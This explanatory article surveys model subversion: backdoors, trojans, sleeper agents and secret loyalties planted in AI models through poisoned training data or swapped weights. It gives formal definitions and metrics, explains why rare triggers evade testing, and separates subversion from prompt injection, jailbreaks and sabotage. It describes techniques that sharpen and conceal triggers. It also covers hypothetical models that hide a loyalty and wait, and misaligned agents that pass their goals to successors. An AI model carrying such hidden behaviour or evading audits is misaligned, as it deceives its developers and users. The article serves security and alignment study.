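# Model subversion: malicious behaviour deliberately built into AI models

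## What model subversion is

Model subversion is an attack in which someone tampers with an AI model's development so that the finished model serves the attacker's aims. The planted behaviour may appear only under certain conditions, or it may affect everything the model does. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares such a model to a sleeper agent, a spy who lives an ordinary life until ordered to act.

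Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that passes its tests and serves nearly every customer well. But when it writes code for one country's defence contractors, it occasionally adds a security flaw of a kind that human programmers also introduce. An attacker built in this behaviour before the assistant went on sale and knows where to look for the flaws. Because the contractors' own tool adds them, the attacker doesn't have to break into the contractors' networks to plant them.

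Banerjee and Aarne open with a longer version of this story. In 2028, Chinese intelligence officers corrupt the training data of a leading American coding model, and its developer finds out nine months after release. By then nobody can tell safe code from compromised code, and government and industry have to rewrite years of work. Attackers who plant flaws in conventional software must work on each system separately, whereas one subverted model reaches everybody who uses it. In an earlier essay on the same scenario, however, Banerjee writes that testers would quite plausibly have caught a behaviour that switches on in every American codebase. A behaviour triggered by one obscure phrase would be easier to hide, but it would affect only the codebases that contain the phrase.

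### From web text to working assistant

What an attacker can tamper with depends on how developers build models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes general-purpose AI systems as programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows handwritten instructions. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine what the model does. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake a little less likely.

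Developers first gather text, mostly from the public web, and filter out what they do not want. For the largest models, the collection contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any staff could read. Developers then pretrain the model on this text. In this first and largest training stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

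Post-training turns a model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. Developers show the model worked examples, have people or other models pick the better of its answers, and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Most post-training data comes from private sources, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, so outsiders have less chance to tamper with it. This stage also matters more than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

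During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and record how well each one predicts text that was not in its training data. They choose one checkpoint to release and deploy it, either by running it on servers that answer users' requests or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned data, in pretraining or post-training, as an attacker's main way to interfere with this process. They also worry that an attacker could train a corrupt model elsewhere and swap it in for the genuine checkpoint.

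### Why there is no code to inspect

The arithmetic inside a neural network is simple. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early demonstration of this kind of attack on image recognition, write the output of layer *i* as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous layer, wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ is a further set of learned numbers and φ is a fixed function. Today's language models have a more elaborate structure, but training sets their learned numbers in the same way. Training adjusts w and b to make the total error over all the training examples as small as possible. An attacker's examples count towards that total like any others. If they consistently pair some signal with some response, weights that reproduce the pairing give a lower total error, so training moves towards them.

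Gu and colleagues describe a subverted model as two networks side by side. One performs the intended task, the other detects the attacker's signal, and a final layer lets the second network's output override the first's. An engineer could spot the extra network. But the customer usually specifies the network's structure, so the attacker has to fit both tasks into a single set of weights by training on poisoned examples. The subverted model then has the same structure as a clean one and differs only in its weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, contrast this with malicious programs, where an analyst can at least learn something by reading the code.

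Anderson, Irvine and Schell argue in *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare* that reading source code cannot show a conventional system to be clean either. An attacker can write the malicious part so obscurely that reviewers leave it alone, or can corrupt the compiler (the program that translates source code into a form the machine runs) so that the malicious part never appears in the source. But models are harder to inspect, because a single weight has very little meaning on its own, while a patient reader can work out what a line of code means. Defenders therefore have to study how large numbers of weights act together. Banerjee and Aarne think this can often detect backdoors that tests of outward behaviour miss.

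### What integrity means for an AI system

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (keeping sensitive information secret), integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (keeping systems running when people need them). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but can leave the weights unchanged. Flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding breaches availability. Model subversion breaches integrity, without necessarily copying anything out or interrupting service.

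Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as the absence of "secret or unauthorized modifications" that might corrupt what an AI system does, including its answers. The definition covers the weights, training data and computing infrastructure, during development and after release. A modification can violate integrity by being either secret or unauthorised. An engineer who slips examples into a dataset without permission makes an unauthorised change. A chief executive may have full authority to order a change but hide it from the people who use the model, and Banerjee and Aarne count that as an attack on integrity too.

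They also argue that integrity has had less attention than the other two aims. Outages cost companies money, so companies have a commercial incentive to protect availability, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for keeping model weights confidential. They write that no equivalent framework for integrity maps the threats, defines security levels or gives concrete guidance. The claim about mapping is slightly overstated, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a taxonomy of attacks on AI. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, the taxonomy sorts attacks by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. It covers poisoning and supply-chain attacks and pairs each category with countermeasures and their limitations.

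### Sabotage, and three forms of subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on AI integrity into two classes. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, reliable or efficient. Model subversion embeds malicious behaviour in a model, so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. They distinguish three forms of subversion, in rising order of sophistication.

Systematic ideological bias is a steady political slant. Their example is a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party. Government staff use it every day, and its slant gradually influences policy discussions and intelligence assessments. They consider this the least worrying form, since evaluators can expose it by asking the model repeatedly about politically sensitive topics. Removing the slant is harder than finding it. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so any official verdict on a model's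 bias is likely to start a political dispute.

A basic backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, which can be a phrase or a circumstance. Banerjee and Aarne describe an autonomous drone that functions normally until it recognises a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target. The coding assistant that misbehaves only for defence contractors also has a basic backdoor. Attackers can already build backdoors, and a backdoor, unlike a general slant, can stay inactive throughout an evaluation.

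A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. It schemes on the attacker's behalf in any situation and chooses its own means. For instance, if an AI company used such a model to write training data for its next model, the loyal model could pass on its loyalty through that data. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models at the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but that models might soon have them. Banerjee ranks secret loyalty as the most severe long-term threat of the three. His ranking assumes that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition in a model and that outsiders will find it difficult to prove the disposition is there. He calls both assumptions plausible but uncertain.

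The line between a backdoor and a loyalty is not sharp. Banerjee and Aarne say in a footnote that the main difference is how capable the model is, and that the attacker's method may be identical, so the same poisoned data could produce a crude bias in a weak model and strategic behaviour in a strong one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 position paper, uses two scales instead of a ladder. One measures how wide a range of circumstances activates the behaviour, and the other measures how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A classic backdoor is low on both scales, while the most feared kind of loyalty is high on both.

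Researchers have already built something between a backdoor and a broad secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models of three sizes to favour one particular politician. When a user voiced extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act; otherwise they behaved as ordinary assistants. Like a backdoor, this loyalty has an activating condition, but the condition is a kind of situation rather than a fixed phrase. The models also compose their own replies. The judgement that secret loyalties lie in the future therefore holds only for the broad kind. According to the research agenda, it is an open question whether anyone can build that kind with current methods.

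### Older names for the same idea

Security specialists wrote about subversion long before anyone applied the word to AI. Anderson and colleagues use Myers's 1980 definition, the "covert and methodical undermining" of a system's controls over its lifetime. In their account, a subverter hides a mechanism called an artifice in the system at any stage from design to maintenance. The artifice does nothing until a unique trigger activates it, perhaps years later, and the person who plants it is usually not the person who uses it. Ordinary testing will miss it because it is dormant during the tests. In demonstrations in the early 1970s, a manufacturer could not find some artifices in its own system even after the testers said they were there and explained how they worked.

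The word "trojan" has a separate origin in "Trojan horse", which security researchers were using by the early 1970s for a program with a useful open function and a harmful hidden one. The term was being applied to neural networks by 2013, when Geigel published "Neural network trojan", which *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites.

Two papers from 2017 set the terms for much of the later work. Gu and colleagues wrote of a "backdoored neural network", or BadNet. Their victim is a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model, or downloads a ready-made one, and checks it only by measuring its accuracy on held-back examples. Their backdoored street-sign recogniser would pass such a check, with less than a 1% loss of accuracy on ordinary images, yet it read stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. Liu and colleagues, who issued the first version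 of their paper as a Purdue technical report that year, wrote of trojans. Their attacker has no part in the original training and no access to its data, but downloads a published model, retrains it in minutes or hours and redistributes the altered copy. The two terms have since become interchangeable, and Liu uses both "trojan attack" and "backdoor attack" for the same thing in *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*.

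The term "sleeper agents" came into use for AI models with a 2024 paper of that name by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Banerjee describes the method as fine-tuning a language model to behave normally in most contexts but do something malicious, such as writing vulnerable code, when it detects a specific trigger. This is structurally a backdoor. The paper drew attention because the behaviour survived the safety training that companies use to make models well behaved. *BadNets* had earlier reported similar persistence. Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign recogniser on Swedish signs and found that the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

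"Secret loyalty" is the newest of the terms. Lamerton and Roger credit Davidson and colleagues' work on the risk of AI-enabled coups with identifying it as a distinct kind of attack. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the position paper behind the research agenda, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. If a company states openly that its model favours the company, the model falls outside this definition.

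Dormancy, the trigger, the trusted insider and the failure of ordinary testing all predate machine learning, and the newer literature has mostly renamed them. Myers's subverter needed access to the system at some point in its life, but someone can now influence a model by publishing text on the open web, without entering the company that trains it. The possible results have also changed. Anderson subverted a version of Linux with eleven lines of code, which could do only what he had written into them, and a BadNet could only put the wrong label on a picture. A language model can write software, give advice and carry out tasks, and one with a secret loyalty would decide which of these best serves its principal.

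## The parts of an embedded behaviour and how they are measured

An embedded behaviour has an activation condition, which determines when it appears, and a payload, which is what the model then does. It may also serve a principal, and it has to stay concealed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a harmless example. Researchers trained a small language model on questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", often accompanied by a user's wrong guess. The model learned to give the correct answer regardless of the guess. But in a fraction of the training examples, a short phrase preceded the question and the target answer agreed with the guess. The trained model corrects a user who suggests Quito, but agrees if the phrase is present.

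In this example, the phrase is the activation condition and agreeing with the user is the payload. There is no principal, since nobody gains from the error. The behaviour stays hidden without extra work, because the model's ordinary answers contain no hint of the phrase and a tester would have to guess it.

Other activation conditions are less clear-cut. The test models in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) include one that responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter but not to ordinary talk about the books. Another shows a political slant only when a user both claims a link to the federal government and asks for a policy position. Payloads vary just as widely, from one fixed sentence to open-ended help for a principal.

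Concealment can fail even if everything else works. For example, a model could serve its principal well but admit its loyalty when asked. Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) therefore treats hiding a loyalty as a separate condition from having one, and as the one models are least certain to meet. Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, whereas nobody can read a human sleeper agent's thoughts.

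### The formal definition of a backdoor

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and θ for the model's weights. The model gives each possible response a probability, p_θ(y | x). Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write g(x, t) for the prompt that results from applying a trigger t to x. Often g just inserts a word, but it can also rewrite the whole prompt in a certain style or sentence pattern. If y* is the response the attacker wants, a backdoored model meets two conditions:

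p_θ(y | x) ≈ p_clean(y | x) for ordinary prompts x

p_θ(y* | g(x, t)) is high for triggered prompts

To produce such a model, an attacker trains on two sets of examples together. One set pairs ordinary prompts with good answers, and the other pairs triggered prompts with the attacker's answers. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where the sum runs over both sets. The quantity −log p is close to zero when the model gives the target answer a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Only weights that detect the trigger can fit both sets.

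Attackers can teach a model the condition more precisely by including near misses in the training data. These are prompts that resemble triggered ones but come with ordinary answers. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their loyal model without near misses, and it misbehaved in 22% of conversations that only resembled the triggering situation. The version trained with near misses misbehaved in 1.5%.

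Theorists have definitions that don't depend on training data. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, start from an original function f and an input x* that serves as the trigger. A function f* is a backdoored version of f if

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

In words, the two functions disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs, including the trigger. This condition also covers an attacker who edits the weights directly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first produces a model and a secret key, and the second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's answer changes. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan-approval model, and whoever holds the key can tell an applicant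 which digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan.

### Activation breadth and action breadth

All these definitions assume that the attacker decides in advance what a triggered model will do. A broad secret loyalty has no single y*, because the model itself works out what would help its principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore uses two dimensions, activation breadth (the range of circumstances in which the behaviour activates) and action breadth (the model's freedom to choose what to do). The forms of subversion can be roughly placed on these dimensions as follows.

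| Behaviour | Activation breadth | Action breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | Narrow: one phrase or signal | Narrow: one prescribed output |
| Constant political bias | Broad: any relevant conversation | Narrow: the same slant each time |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Fairly narrow: a kind of situation | Intermediate: one aim, pursued in the model's own words |
| Loyalty activated by a password | Narrow: the password | Broad: whatever helps the principal |
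| Broad secret loyalty | Broad: any situation | Broad: whatever helps the principal |

Lamerton and Roger instead place behaviours on a single scale from backdoors to secret loyalties. They call the scale payload generality, but describe it by how many circumstances activate the behaviour. Payload and activation are better treated as separate dimensions, because constant bias and the password-activated loyalty are each broad on one and narrow on the other. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension.

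Some cases are still hard to classify. A political bias is always on, but it can only show when politics comes up. It may also favour a set of opinions rather than a particular actor, in which case it has no principal and isn't a loyalty. A backdoor's activation breadth depends on whose prompts one counts. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. It would rarely activate across all users but might activate constantly at that company.

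A broadly loyal model that waits is the hardest case to classify. Banerjee expects that such a model's best strategy would be to behave well for a long time, until it can gain real leverage for its principal. It would look for opportunities in every conversation but act in almost none. Its activation is as broad as possible when measured by its internal processing, but its outputs look like those of a model with a backdoor and a very rare trigger.

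Action breadth is also hard to put a number on. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* reports one attempt, which sorted a loyal model's responses into five categories, such as motivational and informational help, and calculated their entropy:

H = − Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of responses in category k. Entropy is zero if every response falls in one category and highest if responses are spread evenly over all five. Further training raised entropy from 0.54 to 0.81, though only in one small model with one principal, and another language model sorted the responses into categories. Entropy is also a weak measure of judgement, because a model that picked among the five kinds of action at random would get the highest possible score.

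### Attack success and false activation

The commonest measurement is the attack success rate (ASR). For M triggered test prompts,

ASR = (1/M) Σ 1[f(g(xᵢ, t)) = yᵢ*]

where f(x) is the model's response and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) pairs it with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test prompts that the model answers correctly. In the experiment with capital cities, a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00, and a stealthy one leaves clean accuracy at about 0.88, where it was before. An attack that ruined clean accuracy would be little use, because the model's owner would notice.

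When responses are free text, researchers have to decide what counts as the payload. Iwahana and colleagues study backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and they count any response without the usual refusal phrases as a success, even if it is muddled and useless. A stricter test would give a lower success rate for the same model, so rates from different studies are often not comparable.

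A clean model may also produce the payload occasionally. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) therefore uses only inputs whose correct label differs from the attacker's target in its classification tests. It also reports the success rate for an unpoisoned model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a threshold in advance for models from AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its difference from a control model had to be above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 models passed, so a researcher who tests a detection method on such models should first check that the behaviour is present.

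The false activation rate is the share of ordinary prompts on which the payload appears anyway. For N untriggered prompts,

false activation rate = (1/N) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) contains the payload]

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested each version of its backdoor on 5,000 general queries and 1,000 triggered ones. One-word triggers misfired on about 1% of general queries, and combinations of two or more words on 0.3% at most. Attack success stayed above 94% throughout. With only 5,000 general queries, a backdoor that never misfired in the test could still have a true misfire rate as high as about 0.06%, at the 95% confidence level.

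### Selectivity, divergence and repeated attempts

Random prompts rarely come close to the activation condition, so a low false activation rate doesn't prove that the behaviour is precise. Selectivity measures how well it stays off in the hard cases. Lamerton and Roger use two versions:

activation selectivity = 1 − activation rate with the right principal but the wrong situation

principal selectivity = 1 − activation rate in the right situation but with another politician

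Overall accuracy can also hide a leaking backdoor. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model label positive reviews as negative. It tests the model on near copies of the trigger and counts errors on positive and negative reviews separately. Suppose a change to the weights makes the model mislabel four more positive reviews in every hundred but correctly label four more negative ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy stays the same even though the backdoor has begun to fire on near copies of the trigger.

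Accuracy records only whether answers are right. For a finer comparison, one can look at the probabilities that a clean model, P, and an altered one, Q, give to each possible next token v. Lamerton and Roger calculate the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

and average it over the tokens of responses in ordinary chats. It is zero if the models agree exactly. If the clean model is evenly split between two words and the altered model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Their three main loyal models averaged less than that.

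A figure this small means that the models behave almost identically on ordinary prompts, but it can't rule out a rare and drastic change. A divergence of 10 nats on one token in a million would add only 0.00001 to the average. The comparison also requires a clean copy of the model, which a customer who suspects tampering may not have.

Some payloads are tasks, such as writing a working program, where a model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Estimates from exactly k attempts are noisy, so *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), a study of whether small models can write scripts for intruders, generated ten responses per prompt. If c out of m responses succeed, the estimate is

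pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is about 53%. For a payload that gets only one chance, pass@1 is the figure to look at.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare triggers

Suppose a fraction q of test prompts contains the trigger. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

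1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and a developer runs 100,000 tests, the chance that at least one test contains the trigger is 1 − (0.999999)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests.

If a behaviour is active on one prompt in a hundred, 100 tests have a 63% chance of finding it, and 300 have a 95% chance. In 100,000 tests it would appear about 1,000 times. The more often a behaviour is active, the fewer tests it takes to find, which is why a constant political bias is much easier to find than a backdoor.

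A tester who meets the trigger may still miss the payload. If the payload follows only 70% of the time, the 9.5% falls to 6.8%, and the tester also has to recognise it, which is hard if it looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Users run far more prompts than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast evaluation sets of hundreds or thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models handle every day. A billion queries would contain the one-in-a-million trigger about 1,000 times.

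Jones and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each prompt i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). They estimate these probabilities for a small set of prompts and extrapolate from the ten highest to a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method suits behaviours that grow gradually more likely as prompts become more provocative. It would probably fail on a well-made backdoor, because the probability stays near zero unless a prompt contains the exact trigger, so the ten highest values would not reveal it.

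Other methods estimate the probability of rare events without waiting for them to occur by chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, where plain random sampling is infeasible, and uses the model's internal activity instead. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to produce the event. Both methods need a target event, which a tester who suspects an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

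Testers may find a backdoor more easily when it activates by mistake than by guessing its trigger. A backdoor that activates on 0.3% of ordinary prompts has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 tests, however rare its trigger is.

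## How subversion differs from other attacks and from accidental flaws

A tester who catches a model misbehaving still has to find out why. The model may contain a backdoor, it may have followed instructions hidden in a web page, or it may have learned the behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Deleting the web page would stop the misbehaviour only in the second case.

### One method, two results

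Data poisoning is a method of attack, while model subversion and sabotage are among the results an attacker may use it to achieve.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an early attack on spam filters. Researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails. A filter trained on these messages began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, and it blocked so much genuine mail that it was no longer useful. This attack was sabotage, but the researchers could have used the same method to build a backdoor by teaching the filter to let through any message containing one rare word.

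Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the training examples to ruin a model's overall accuracy, but several wrong labels can be enough to change its answer on one chosen input.

Attackers can also change the weights directly for either purpose. Banerjee and Aarne consider such changes a lesser threat because they are easy to spot. Weights set to zero are visible in the model, and adding random noise makes its errors jump compared with earlier checkpoints. But both are forms of sabotage. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who carefully retrains the weights to add a backdoor, because a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance intact would cause no such jump. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who swaps the checkpoint for a weaker or malicious model.

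An attacker who compromises the training code has the same choice. Many developers use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. An attacker who controls this randomness can make the model worse at recognising certain classes of object. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker can also plant a backdoor, particularly if the customer has outsourced the training.

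Attackers can change a model's structure to subvert it or to attack it in other ways. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, covers both in its entry *Modify AI Model Architecture*. The entry includes adding useless operations that increase the computation needed to run a model, and adding a separate network that changes the model's behaviour for certain inputs, which is a backdoor.

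The two results can overlap. An attacker could use the dropout method to make a surveillance system bad at recognising one type of vehicle, and then drive that type past the cameras. The system is less capable, as in sabotage, but the attacker benefits from a particular mistake, as with the backdoored drone that ignores marked targets. Benchmarks should reveal the damage when a rival gains by making a model worse at its job in general, but a selective failure may hardly affect them.

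### Where the malice resides

Subversion is easier to tell from other attacks if one asks where the malicious part is. The table compares typical cases.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Where the malice resides | What survives a restart | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model subversion | The model, usually through its training | In the model's learned behaviour | The behaviour, in every copy of the weights | The attacker or the principal |
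| Model sabotage | The model, by the same methods | In the damage to the model | The poorer performance | A rival of the developer or user |
| Attack on training infrastructure | The machines or software that train models | In the infrastructure | The fault, until engineers repair it | A rival who gains time |
| Weight theft | Nothing, in the simplest case | In what the thief does with the copy | The thief's copy | The thief |
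| Prompt injection | Text that the model will read | In that text | Usually nothing, unless the model reads the text again | The author of the text |
| Jailbreak | The user's own prompt | In the prompt | Nothing in the model, though the prompt may work again | The user |
| Malicious code in a model file | The file that contains the model | In code that runs when a computer loads the file | The code, which runs at each loading | Whoever gains access to the computer |

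MITRE describes persistence as keeping access despite restarts and changed credentials, and mentions poisoned training data and manipulated models as common ways to achieve it. Prompt injection usually doesn't persist. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, so it may follow a sentence in a web page as if its user had written it, but once the page is gone from its input, the model behaves as before. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that someone has entered as data.

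Some injected text lasts beyond a single task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes attacks on agents that keep a memory between tasks. An attacker can get malicious records into this memory just by interacting with the agent, and the records can mislead it in later tasks. The report also describes the "Rules File Backdoor", in which an attacker hides instructions in a configuration file that guides an AI coding assistant. The assistant may then write insecure code for as long as the file remains in the project. A subverted coding model could have the same effect, but this attack is a prompt injection, despite its name. The model's weights are clean, so deleting the file would help and installing a fresh copy of the model would not.

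A restart is therefore only a rough test. A better test is to run the same weights on a clean machine, with an empty memory and no outside documents. If some prompt can still produce the behaviour, the cause is in the model.

Backdoors and jailbreaks both let someone make a model misbehave by typing a prompt. The difference is that an attacker creates a backdoor on purpose, whereas a jailbreak exploits a weakness that the developer failed to remove. An attack can also combine the two. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoned human feedback can give a model a backdoor word that works as a universal jailbreak. A user who types the word is jailbreaking the model, but the word works only because an attacker subverted the model earlier.

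Theft requires only the ability to read the weights, while a checkpoint swap requires the ability to replace them. But theft can also help an attacker subvert a model. A thief can study the weights to design a better attack, or add a backdoor to the stolen copy and release it. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models* covers the release of altered versions of open-source models. In such cases, only people who download the altered version have a subverted model.

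Banerjee and Aarne leave out attacks that merely slow AI development, such as bugs planted in training infrastructure, although they think these quite plausible in an arms race. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI to conventional security taxonomies. An intruder in a training cluster might crash a training run or poison its data, but only the poisoning could subvert the model.

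An attacker who puts malicious code in a model file is targeting the computer that opens it. This is easy to confuse with subversion because the victim downloads a harmful "model" in both cases. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can execute code when opened. MITRE's *Embed Malware* notes that the model in such a file may still work as expected while the code lets the attacker run commands or steal data. Saving the weights in a format that holds only numbers would remove the code but not a backdoor in the weights.

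### Where the standard schemes disagree

Banerjee and Aarne classify sabotage and subversion as attacks on integrity because both involve tampering with the model. NIST classifies a general loss of performance under availability because users can no longer get reliable service. NIST's approach suits a company that wants to know what harm it has suffered, but Banerjee and Aarne's is more useful for protecting a model from tampering, since many of the same safeguards apply to sabotage and subversion.

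NIST's notion of integrity is also wider in that it covers attacks that don't alter the model. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. Prompt injection can do this, so they list it under integrity beside backdoor poisoning. For generative AI, they add misuse as a fourth attacker goal alongside availability, integrity and privacy. They list some techniques under more than one goal, such as backdoor poisoning, which appears under both integrity and privacy.

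MITRE groups attacks by technique, and its categories do not separate sabotage from subversion. *Poison AI Model* covers both changes limited to particular topics or facts and general loss of performance. Its parent entry, *Manipulate AI Model*, groups altered weights and altered architecture with malware in the model file. This grouping is useful for protecting the file, since an intruder who can overwrite it can do any of these things, but it is less useful to an investigator trying to find out which of them happened to a misbehaving model.

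The catalogue is also inconsistent about whether an attack needs a trigger. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* describes a hidden vulnerability that a trigger activates later. A constant political slant has no trigger, so it doesn't fit that description even if poisoned data caused it, but it does fit *Poison AI Model*, which requires no trigger.

The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) launched the TrojAI programme in 2019. Its final report, by Reese and colleagues, defines a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when it meets a specific trigger. NIST's glossary similarly defines a trojan as responding to a signal from the attacker, which must be rare in normal use to avoid suspicion. Because both definitions require a trigger, they exclude constant biases and broad secret loyalties, which are also forms of subversion.

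Defining subversion as requiring a trigger would also exclude some targeted poisoning, in which the attacker trains a model to give the wrong answer on a few particular inputs, such as photographs of one person, and doesn't need to add a signal to those inputs later. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs. Targeted poisoning requires only control of the training data, and it is still subversion if the wrong answers serve the attacker, even without a separate trigger.

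### Flaws that nobody planted

These schemes all assume an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Ordinary misalignment isn't subversion for the same reason. If people reward a model for pleasing answers and it learns to flatter them, the result may be harmful, but no one set out to produce it.

Accidental misalignment could still lead to subversion. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, because such an agent might tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. The successor would then be subverted, even though the older model acquired those goals by accident.

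The TrojAI researchers found their definition of a trojan hard to apply, even to models they knew were clean, because a network that keeps misclassifying one kind of input may have a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool an untampered model, caused further confusion. The test team tried to reduce both problems by training models to be accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but detectors still raised false alarms.

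Some clean models had flaws that an adversary could exploit much like a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts satellite images by type of facility. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a pitch as evidence of a school. An army that found this out could build a pitch on its base, and the pitch would work as a trigger even though nobody had tampered with the model.

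The final report uses two names for such flaws. Its section on language models calls them "natural trojans", harmful behaviours that arise from patterns in benign training data. The preceding section instead uses "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. The second name is better for separating accidents from attacks, a distinction that the report's summary says natural trojans blur.

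To measure these flaws, the TrojAI researchers asked how much a background feature affects a model's errors while the true class stays the same. Let Y be the true class, Zᵢ a background feature such as the time of day, and M a variable that is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The effect of changing the feature from z′ to z is

ACEᵢ(z′ → z | y) = E[M | Zᵢ = z, Y = y] − E[M | Zᵢ = z′, Y = y]

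where E stands for the average and ACE for average causal effect. If a model misreads 10% of military bases in clear weather and 40% in cloudy weather, the effect of cloud is 0.30.

The researchers tried this on a model that sorted satellite images into about 60 categories and was right 67% of the time. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rate at other hours by about 14 standard errors. They had searched hundreds of time windows for the largest difference, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the search alone. It is less clear that the hour itself caused the gap, because the formula treats background features as independent of one another. Many imaging satellites pass over a given place at about the same time each day, so the hour may partly stand in for location.

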